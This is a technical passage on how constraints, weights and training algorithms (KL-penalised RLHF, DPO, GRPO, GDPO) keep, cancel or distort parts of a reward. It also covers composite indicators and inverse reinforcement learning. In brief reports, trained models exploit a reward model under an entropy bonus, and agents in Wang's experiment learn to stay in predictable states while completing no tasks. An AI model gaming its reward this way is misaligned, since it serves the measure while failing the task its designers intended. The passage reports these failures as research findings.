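A constraint is *slack* if the chosen option meets it with room to spare. Its *shadow price* is the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint is relaxed. If the agent can mix A and B, and the required average safety t is between 2 and 6, the best average speed is

10 − 0.75(t − 2).

Each extra point of required safety reduces speed by 0.75 points, so the shadow price is 0.75, the same as the weight at which A and B tie. For t below 2, the constraint is slack and its shadow price is zero.

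When the agent can mix options freely, a slack constraint has no effect. Suppose removing the constraint would let the agent do better by choosing an option that the constraint rules out. Then mixing a small chance of that option into the current choice would still meet the constraint and would improve on the current choice, so the current choice couldn't have been the best one allowed.

This argument fails if the agent can't mix options. With a required safety of 2.5, the agent picks C, which exceeds the requirement by 0.5, but removing the constraint makes it switch to A. The shadow price is also zero, because lowering the requirement to 2.4 doesn't let the agent do any better. Someone checking whether a constraint matters therefore has to remove it and see whether the choice changes, unless they know that the options can be mixed.

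*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which using the correct shadow price as a penalty weight leads to a solution that breaks the constraint. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the best achievable value of cos x is 0.8 and the shadow price is 0.75. But minimising cos x + 0.75 sin x leads to x = π/2, where sin x is 1, above the limit. Any weight below 1 gives the same result, while any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives cos x its worst possible value.

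They recommend solving the constrained problem itself, with a method suited to its structure and scale. They illustrate this with a method that adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the system violates the constraint and lowering it towards zero while the constraint is satisfied with room to spare. This recovered the right answer in the example, as long as they damped the adjustments enough. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. No fixed weight they tried hit the target, but the adjustable weight hit it across a wide range of settings.

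Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make a designer more accountable. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit openly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes it too, but can pass for routine tuning. (Weights in language-model training raise further problems, covered in "How the training algorithm drops or changes parts of a reward".)

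### Tie-breakers

Some terms affect the agent's choice only between options that are otherwise equal. If we add an option D with a speed of 10 and a safety of 1, and set w = 0.001, safety is still inert among A, B and C, but it makes the agent prefer A to D. With any positive weight below 0.2, the agent ranks the four options by speed and uses safety only to break ties, because the smallest difference in speed is 1 and the largest difference in safety is 5.

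No weight reproduces strict priority for mixtures. Suppose the agent picks B with probability p and A otherwise. This mixture is slower than D by 3p, so an agent that gives speed strict priority ranks it below D. But the mixture is also more than 1 point safer than D, so with any positive weight on safety it scores higher than D when p is small enough. A weight of zero fails too, because A and D then tie. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function reproduces a strict order of priority among several rewards, except where only one of them matters.

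A tie-breaker also needs an optimiser that is sensitive to small differences. With w = 0.001 and β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser would pick A over D barely more than half the time.

### The cone of objectives behind a choice

Let speed have a weight u and safety a weight v. Then A is best, possibly tied, exactly when

3u ≥ 4v and 2u ≥ v.

The first condition holds when A scores at least as much as B, and the second when A scores at least as much as C. Neither has a constant term, so both still hold if the two weights are multiplied by the same positive number. If two pairs of weights satisfy the conditions, so does their sum. A set with these properties is a *convex cone*. On a graph of v against u, this one is a wedge with its tip at the origin.

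Apart from the origin, C's cone contains only pairs in which both weights are negative. For example, with u = v = −1, the totals are −12 for A, −13 for B and −11 for C. So C is best only for some objectives that penalise both speed and safety.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that a policy that is optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for any combination of them with non-negative weights. Adding a term with any positive weight therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged if that policy is the only optimal one for the original reward function and is also optimal for the extra term alone.

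*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses these cones to test whether a robot's reward function agrees with a person's. The test requires every policy that is optimal for the robot to be optimal for the person as well. Requiring only that the person's preferred policy be optimal for the robot would be too weak, because the cone includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal, and on its boundary several policies can tie. The test is specific to an environment, because the cone depends on what each action leads to.

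A small change in the weights can change the agent's choice only if the objective starts near the boundary of the cone. The weight on safety, w, can rise sevenfold from 0.1 without changing the choice of A, but a rise of 0.02 from 0.74 is enough to change it. A large change in the weights can change the choice from much further inside the cone, but only if it crosses the boundary, which doubling both u and v never does.

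### Stated weight and measured influence

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) says that weighted sums are still very common despite their limits, partly because people can read each weight as its objective's relative importance. But a term with a large weight may contribute little to the differences between options.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this in *composite indicators*, which combine several scores into one index, often to rank countries or universities. They measure the influence of a component xᵢ on the index y by the *correlation ratio*:

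Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

The numerator measures how much the average index score varies with xᵢ. The ratio is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ were the same for everyone. When the average index score is a linear function of xᵢ, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the index and xᵢ.

The paper's example is a dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. The correlation ratio is then 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but its formula gives 1/9.) Even if the dean rescales the scores to have equal variances, correlation can still give equally weighted scores unequal influence. With a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration,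 and none with publications, the ratios are 0.66 for teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. Teaching and administration have higher ratios because a lecturer who scores well on one tends to score well on the other, and the index counts both.

The table shows some of their results for the United Nations' Human Development Index and the *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking.

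| Index | Component | Stated weight | Correlation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| | GDP per capita | 33% | 0.84 |
| University ranking, 2008 | Academics' opinions | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Employers' opinions | 10% | 0.54 |
| | Citations | 20% | 0.38 |
| | Teacher–student ratio | 20% | 0.21 |

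In the university ranking, employers' opinions have half the weight of the teacher–student ratio but more than twice its correlation ratio. In the development index, enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy and about the same correlation ratio. The index's four components have correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with each other, so they rank countries similarly, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

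Each index can be summarised by the largest mismatch between the relative weight and relative influence of its parts, where 0 means perfect agreement. The mismatch was 0.36 for the Shanghai university ranking, 0.42 for the *Times Higher* ranking and 0.63 for the 2009 development index. The 2010 development index, which has three equally weighted parts, had a mismatch of only 0.07. The Sustainable Society Index had the worst mismatch, at 0.91. Two of its parts have equal weights but correlation ratios of 0.64 and 0.06, because some of its parts are negatively correlated.

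A high correlation ratio doesn't show that a weight is decisive. In the 2009 development index, all four ratios are high because the components are strongly correlated, which is also why changing the weights should have little effect on the ranking. The weights still set exact rates of exchange between the components. Whatever the correlations are, a country needs to gain three points on the enrolment scale to make up for losing one on the life-expectancy scale.

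Finding out whether a weight is decisive requires changing it and recomputing the result. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, did this. Moving its two largest weights by 5 percentage points left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation above 0.99. A much larger redistribution still gave a rank correlation of 0.957, but it moved ten jurisdictions into different tiers. A change in weights can therefore have little effect on the overall ranking and still determine which tier a country falls into.

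### How far weights can be corrected

A designer might try to choose weights that give each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues show that, if the relationships are linear, exactly one set of weights does this, but some may be negative. Of the five indices they tried to correct, four needed negative weights.

*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula for weights that make the components' relative contributions to the index's variance exactly what the designer intended. Suppose two components have equal variances and a correlation of 0.7, and the second should correlate twice as strongly with the index as the first. The formula then gives them weights in the ratio −0.4 to 1.3. Both components have the intended influence, but because the first has a negative weight, an agent that maximises the index gains by doing worse on it.

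*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) found the same problem in the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's designers wanted reporting practices to count twice as much as each of the other three components. The weights that achieve this are 1.30 for reporting and 0.12, −0.46 and 0.05 for the others. When the researchers ruled out negative weights, reporting got almost all the weight and the others got effectively zero, but reporting had only 37% of the total measured influence. The other three shared the remaining 63% only because they correlate with reporting, so the correlation ratio can be high even for a component with no weight in the index.

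Correcting the weights works well when the components are only weakly correlated. The Water Retention Index, which measures how well land holds water, gives its five components equal weights, but their shares of influence on the index ranged from 10% to 31%. Becker and colleagues made the shares equal by using weights between 0.10 and 0.29.

### Deleting a term that never changes the choice

If a term never changes the choice, deleting it makes the objective shorter and easier to check without changing the agent's behaviour. Becker and colleagues similarly suggest that the designers of the Resource Governance Index could drop three of its four components, because the fourth, reporting practices, already contains most of their information.

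But a term that doesn't affect the choice among the present options may affect the choice among others. With w = 0.5, the agent picks A, and it would still pick A if the designer deleted the safety term. Suppose A then becomes unavailable. With the safety term, the agent picks B, by 10 to 9.5, and without it the agent picks C, by 8 to 7. Adding an option can also make the term matter. If the agent gains an option with a speed of 10.5 and a safety of 0, it still picks A if the safety term is included, but picks the new option if it isn't. A similar problem could arise with the resource index. Its components may be correlated now, but if only reporting counted, governments could improve their reporting and neglect everything else.

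Deleting terms one at a time can also mislead even if the options stay the same. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) uses a standard check of this kind, which recomputes countries' ranks without each indicator in turn. Now suppose an agent's objective has both a weight of 1 on safety and a required safety of at least 4. The agent picks B. It still picks B if the designer deletes either the weight or the requirement, but it picks A if the designer deletes both. (Deletion as a way of auditing written objectives is the subject of "Checking a written objective clause by clause".)

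The objection is right if the options are fixed and the designer deletes only terms that together have no effect on behaviour. It is also right for terms that have no effect in any environment, such as potential shaping for an exact maximiser. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for agents with several objectives: potential shaping leaves the set of nondominated trade-offs unchanged. For any other term, the designer has to judge which options the agent might face later.

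## How the training algorithm drops or changes parts of a reward

An exact maximiser uses a reward only to find the best option, which is why potential shaping never affects it. Algorithms that train language models may instead sort the reward scores, exponentiate them, or subtract an average and divide by a measure of spread, depending on the algorithm. Each of these steps discards some information, and changing only that information has no effect on that algorithm.

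Suppose someone asks a language model for a summary. The model writes a poor one 50% of the time, a fair one 30% and a good one 20%, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

### Sorting the scores

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose each summary a model generates has a 50% chance of being poor, 30% of being fair and 20% of being good. With N = 4, the selected summary is poor only if all four are poor, which has a probability of 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%. It is fair if none are good and at least one is fair, which has a probability of 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 35%. It is good the remaining 59% of the time. *BOND* (2024) derives the distribution of the selected response for any N, assuming only that no two responses get the same reward.

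With N draws, the highest-scoring response is on average at the N/(N + 1) quantile of the model's responses, which is the 80th percentile for N = 4 and the 99th for N = 99. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that N affects the average quality of the chosen response only by raising this percentile. Errors in how the reward model ranks mediocre responses therefore matter less as N grows. The paper's proofs use only the ranking of the scores, so its results hold under any monotone transform of them.

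Soft best-of-N is a small change to best-of-N that makes the size of the gaps between scores matter. It picks one of the N draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a larger λ shrinks the effective differences between responses.

### Penalising distance from a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for straying from a *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximise

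J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of response y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The second sum is the *KL divergence* between the two models. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Rearranging gives R(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this into J(π), the reference model drops out:

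J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π\*(y)].

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*. So π\* is the optimal policy. It starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies the odds between any two responses by exp(gap/β). (This β divides the reward, unlike the Boltzmann chooser's β, which multiplies it.)

The table shows how four versions of the scores affect the chances of a poor, fair or good summary.

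| Scores | Best of 4 | Penalised optimum, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 6%, 35%, 59% | 18%, 29%, 53% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 6%, 35%, 59% | 18%, 29%, 53% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 6%, 35%, 59% | 4%, 16%, 80% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 6%, 35%, 59% | 4%, 7%, 89% |

Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so neither number means much without the other.

### Terms that depend only on the prompt

Adding 5 to every score in the table changes nothing under either procedure. More generally, adding any f(x) that depends only on the prompt x multiplies every exp(R/β) and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

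The same offset f(x) also does not show up in the data that people usually train on. Annotators compare two responses to one prompt, and under the standard *Bradley–Terry* model they prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−[R(y) − R(y′)])). The offset cancels in the difference R(y) − R(y′). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as lemmas that rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the penalty.

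That paper's training method, DPO, relies on this. It writes the reward as β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z and puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the Z terms cancel. DPO can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The cancellation is convenient because Z is hard to estimate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

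Their own method avoids the problem by replacing each score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For the three summaries these are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When scores vary continuously, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives Z a simple formula. Training under the penalty also depends only on ranks, because monotone transforms of the original scores don't change the quantiles. A designer who wants particular gaps between rewards can apply another function to the quantiles. On programming problems, this method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%. A competing method that fits differences in the raw reward reached 26.1%, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

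Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that reward terms that depend only on the prompt also cancel if an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for keeping its output varied, replaces the KL penalty. Although the same terms cancel in both kinds of training, the results can differ. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty was stable, models trained with the entropy bonus quickly learned to exploit the reward model.

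Because these offsets don't affect the model's behaviour, the scores that DPO implies can't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. An offset could affect behaviour if the model had some influence over its prompts. A bonus of 5 for every response to a legal question has no effect while users choose the questions, but it would reward an agent for steering the conversation towards legal questions.

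### Group-relative training

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is now a standard way to train language models. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses.
2. The reward function scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
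4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 3, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −0.71, −0.71, 0 and 1.41.

Adding a constant to all four scores or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. GRPO applies the KL penalty as a separate term, so doubling the rewards doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty either. By contrast, the same doubling raised the good summary's share from 53% to 80% in the penalised optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO combines the reward with the reference model differently from the exponential formula above. With groups of two, its reward amounts to a pairwise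 comparison.

If a task has only right and wrong answers, GRPO trains the model the same way whether a right answer earns 1 point or 10. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) proves that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. On any one prompt, this function has the same optimum as the probability itself, but it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's current success rate on that prompt. A prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time therefore has about five times the weight of one that it gets right half the time, although the written reward is the same for both.

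### Several rewards in one total

Designers often add up several rewards, for instance for a correct answer and for the right format, and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can erase differences in how much better one response scored than another. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages.

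With two responses whose total rewards differ, GRPO uses only their order, as best-of-N does. If the totals are a < b, each is (b − a)/2 from their mean, and their standard deviation is (b − a)/√2. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation cancels the gap b − a and leaves ±1/√2. A response that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward.

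Larger groups preserve some gaps between total rewards, but not how much each reward contributed to a total. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that if the other responses in a group stay fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward. An accurate but badly written image caption can therefore get the same advantage as a fluent but wrong one.

GDPO, the remedy of Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards up, and then rescales all the advantages in the batch together. Before the rescaling, reward totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41.

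GDPO doesn't recover every difference between responses with equal total rewards. Liu and colleagues also mention three responses with equal totals, where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so GDPO gives all three responses zero advantage, although the paper says their advantages would be non-zero.

Normalising each reward separately also introduces priorities that the objective doesn't specify. Suppose that in a group of four responses, one earns only reward A, two earn only reward B, and one earns neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. Before its final rescaling, GDPO gives 0.63 to the response with A and 0.37 to each response with B, because A is rarer in this group.

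The next table compares the four procedures. The last two columns assume groups of three or more.

| Change to the reward | Best-of-N | Penalised optimum | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a constant for each prompt | Inert | Inert | Inert | Inert |
| Multiply the total by ten | Inert | Decisive | Inert | Inert |
| Multiply one of several rewards by ten | Decisive if it reorders responses | Decisive | Decisive | Inert |
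| Change the gaps in a single reward but not the order | Inert | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |

*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar method and proves the contrast in the third row. Under GDPO, a designer who wants one reward to count more has to weight it after normalisation.

GDPO usually beat GRPO by a modest margin in tests. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version does distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained with it never learned the required format.

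In a mathematics experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On problems from the AIME, a hard competition, it scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. It also exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. Its accuracy before training was 29.8%, so GDPO's advantage on these problems was shortening the responses with almost no loss of accuracy.

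Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, proposed the same separate normalisation in the same month. They argue that the model soon maximises an easy format reward, which then dilutes the accuracy reward. A format reward that every response in a group earns can't have this effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Dilution can still happen just before every response earns the reward, when an occasional formatting failure widens the spread of total rewards and so shrinks the advantages for accuracy.

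### When the weight cancels but the term remains

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights can set priorities, by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. Under either algorithm, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and models earned almost all of it within about 100 training steps, losing accuracy at first. The stated weight was a poor guide to the length reward's influence, as it is for the parts of composite indicators.

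GRPO may be insensitive to the length weight because of groups in which every answer is wrong. If two of four wrong answers are short and the length weight is w, the total rewards are 0, 0, w and w. After normalising, the advantages are −0.87 and 0.87 whether w is 1 or 0.01. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising and was about as insensitive.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. This change raised the AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. With this change, lowering the weight on length also consistently increased the number of long responses.

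Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that a weight cancelled by the training algorithm can badly mislead a designer. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, where success earned 10 and failure 0. To speed up learning, Wang also gave the agents a small reward each time their predictions of their next observation improved. These rewards total at most λ = 0.1 per attempt, so they look negligible beside the 10 for success.

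But early in training most groups contain only failures. If attempt i has accumulated a prediction score of sᵢ, and nothing else varies much within the group, its advantage is

(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λ × SD(s)) = (sᵢ − s̄) / SD(s),

and λ cancels. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were all between about 7 and 9, and success fell to 1% or less each time. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly, where they got nothing done. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

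Changing the weight λ within this tenfold range made no difference, although the result depended on including the term at all. The weight would matter if it were small enough for other differences in reward to dominate the group. The reward also isn't strictly potential shaping, because its potential depends on the agent's own predictions. Even true potential shaping cancels only over a whole course of action, whereas Wang's version of GRPO normalised the rewards of individual steps.

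Removing the division fixed the problem with Wang's agents but broke the formatting of Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model, so neither version of GRPO works reliably for every reward.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described earlier, the reward model that ranked every response correctly but trained slowly had a reward variance of 0.11, while the inaccurate models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The uncompressed true reward had a variance of 0.26, and it also produced slower progress in the first passes through the data than one of the inaccurate models. Across the few reward models compared, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

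*MMR1* (2025) proves a related result for single training steps. Under some smoothness assumptions and with small enough steps, the expected gain on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards on that prompt.

How much a small spread in scores matters depends on the algorithm. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Halving all the scores on a prompt therefore halves that prompt's contribution to the RLOO update but leaves the GRPO update unchanged. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes GRPO's division as an adaptive step size.

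GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can prevent slow learning when the rewards vary little, but it makes updates less reliable if the scores are noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the error due to noise in a GRPO update grows at least in inverse proportion to the reward variance. If the noise stays the same and the standard deviation halves, this minimum error quadruples.

Some errors in a reward can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which a response's log-odds rise at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward). Suppose a model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, a half-right one 30% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is then 0.16, so the log-odds of the half-right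 answer rise at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 ≈ 0.10 and those of the correct answer at 0.01 × 0.84 ≈ 0.008. Training therefore mostly reinforces the half-right answer.

If the half-right answer earns nothing instead, the average drops to 0.01. The correct answer then grows at a rate of 0.0099 and the half-right one shrinks. This change can make a large difference to a training algorithm, though it would not affect an exact maximiser, because the correct answer is best either way. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can stall progress for an arbitrarily long time, so scoring it too low can lead to faster improvement than the true reward. They also found that partial credit can harm training if the model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

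Other errors in a reward have almost no effect. If a response is improbable enough at the start, training for a given time with a wrong reward for it produces nearly the same policy as training with the correct reward. An error is also usually harmless if it gives a response a reward below the model's initial average reward, unless that response is the best one.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

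Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so designers have begun to reward responses that differ from others in their group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO then optimises something other than the written reward. They mostly study the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

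Take two responses of quality q₁ and q₂, and let d be the distance between them. With a diversity bonus of weight λ, the rewards are

r₁ = q₁ + λd and r₂ = q₂ + λd.

The two rewards, q₁ + λd and q₂ + λd, have a mean of (q₁ + q₂)/2 + λd. Subtracting this mean gives the first response an advantage of (q₁ − q₂)/2 and the second an advantage of (q₂ − q₁)/2, so the bonus λd cancels for any value of λ. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't reintroduce it, because the standard deviation depends only on the difference between the rewards, q₁ − q₂.

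Subtracting the group mean is normally harmless. When each response's reward depends only on that response, the other responses' rewards carry no information about it, so subtracting their average reduces noise without changing the expected update. With a diversity bonus, however, an unusual response also raises the other responses' bonuses, which raises the mean subtracted from its own reward.

For a group of K responses, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected GRPO update follows

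(effect on the response's own reward) − (effect on the other responses' rewards)/(K − 1).

The correct update for the group's average reward adds the two effects with equal weight. For a pairwise bonus the effects are the same size, so the bonus should count 1 + 1 = 2 times. In GRPO it counts 1 − 1/(K − 1) times. The fraction that survives is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)),

which is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. However large the group, it never reaches one half.

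To test this, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer with one of four letters. The reward was the letter's quality (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus a bonus for choosing a different letter from the rest of the group. With λ = 1, the theory predicts these final probabilities.

| Training | Best option | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
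| GRPO, groups of 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimum of the written reward | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% |

In all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction, the probabilities were close to the predicted values, with absolute errors adding up to at most 0.018. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option even when λ was 5.

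The corrected method, *Team-GRPO*, credits each response with what it adds to the whole group's reward, calculated as the group's total minus a suitably scaled total for the group without that response. With only two responses, it uses the sum of both rewards minus an estimate that doesn't depend on the response being credited. It reached the optimum in the last row with groups of two, four and eight.

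GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries, provides a more realistic test. The model had to answer as a random adult from a given country, so that its answers would match the country's distribution. The reward favoured common answers and penalised a response for agreeing with others in its group. With two responses in a group, the penalty cancels, and the remaining reward favours always giving the majority answer.

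| Squared error on unseen questions | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The untrained model's error was 0.20, so training with GRPO in groups of two made the error much larger. On 97% of the test items, the trained model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Larger groups help only partly. If a country splits 60–40 on a question, GRPO's target is 80–20 with groups of four and 73–27 with groups of eight, and it approaches 70–30 as groups grow.

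Raising a bonus's coefficient, λ, can sometimes restore the part of the reward that the algorithm drops. For a symmetric pairwise bonus added to a quality score, multiplying λ by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the group size, restores the correct update. This factor is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. In the four-letter test, tripling λ moved GRPO with groups of four to the optimum. No factor works for groups of two, because the bonus contributes zero to the update at any λ.

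Rewarding diversity can also fail in larger groups if the reward multiplies quality by diversity, as in r₁ = q₁(1 + λd), where q₁ is the response's quality, d is the distance between responses and λ is the diversity coefficient. For groups of two, the advantage is (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)/2, so a larger λ strengthens the preference for the better response, especially when the two responses differ a lot. With graded qualities and distances, the best coefficient found recovered on average 11% of the optimal value for groups of two, 89% for four and 96% for eight. In an experiment with open-ended prompts, raising λ from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's responses more alike, reducing the average distance between them from 0.193 to 0.147.

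GRPO can also make a reward term change an agent's behaviour when that term is inert in the written objective. Suppose a term rewards each response with the share of its groupmates that it beats in a comparison. These shares always add up to the same total, so no policy can raise the group's average reward from this term. But GRPO still reinforces the responses that beat more of their groupmates, and it gives the term slightly more than its stated weight.

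GRPO changes the objective even if the designer wanted each response judged on its own reward, with the others held fixed, rather than wanting to maximise the group's average. A response's effect on the others' rewards should then count for nothing, but in GRPO it counts negatively. With groups of two, the diversity bonus should still have a positive weight, but it has none.

The group size is usually set in the training code, separately from the reward function. A team that cuts it from four to two to save computing time can switch off a diversity bonus without editing the reward.

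## What behaviour reveals about a reward function, and whether it holds in a new environment

Designers sometimes infer a reward function from behaviour instead of writing one down, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. If two reward functions make an agent behave identically, no record of its behaviour can show which of them it has. An observer therefore can't detect any of the inert changes described so far.

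A reward function is *partially identifiable* if unlimited data of some kind narrows it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. That set is the reward function's class in the invariance partition. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimator, so a better algorithm can't remove it.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that a policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires that following the policy is worth at least as much as taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. They described the extreme case in which every reward is zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, so any policy is optimal, including one that makes a courier circle forever.

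Skalse and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. Under that assumption, a courier that always goes to the workshop can't have a reward of zero everywhere, because it would sometimes deliver directly. But many reward functions are still consistent with its behaviour, including the earlier one that gives −1,000 for direct delivery.

### What each kind of data leaves open

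The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for a single environment. A "complete" course of action begins in a starting state and never stops (after a delivery, the courier receives zero reward forever). A "partial" one can begin in any state and have any length.

| Data | What stays open | What the observer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Which actions are best, but not by how much |
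| Noisily rational policy with known β | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | How much better each action is than the others |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses, known β | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps | The gaps between total returns |
| Noisy comparisons of partial courses, known β | Rewards for impossible steps | The reward of every possible step |
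| Noiseless comparisons of partial courses | Positive scaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, also any change that keeps the order of step rewards and keeps zero at zero | The order of returns |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete courses | At least positive scaling and the two changes listed for noisy comparisons of complete courses | The order of total returns |
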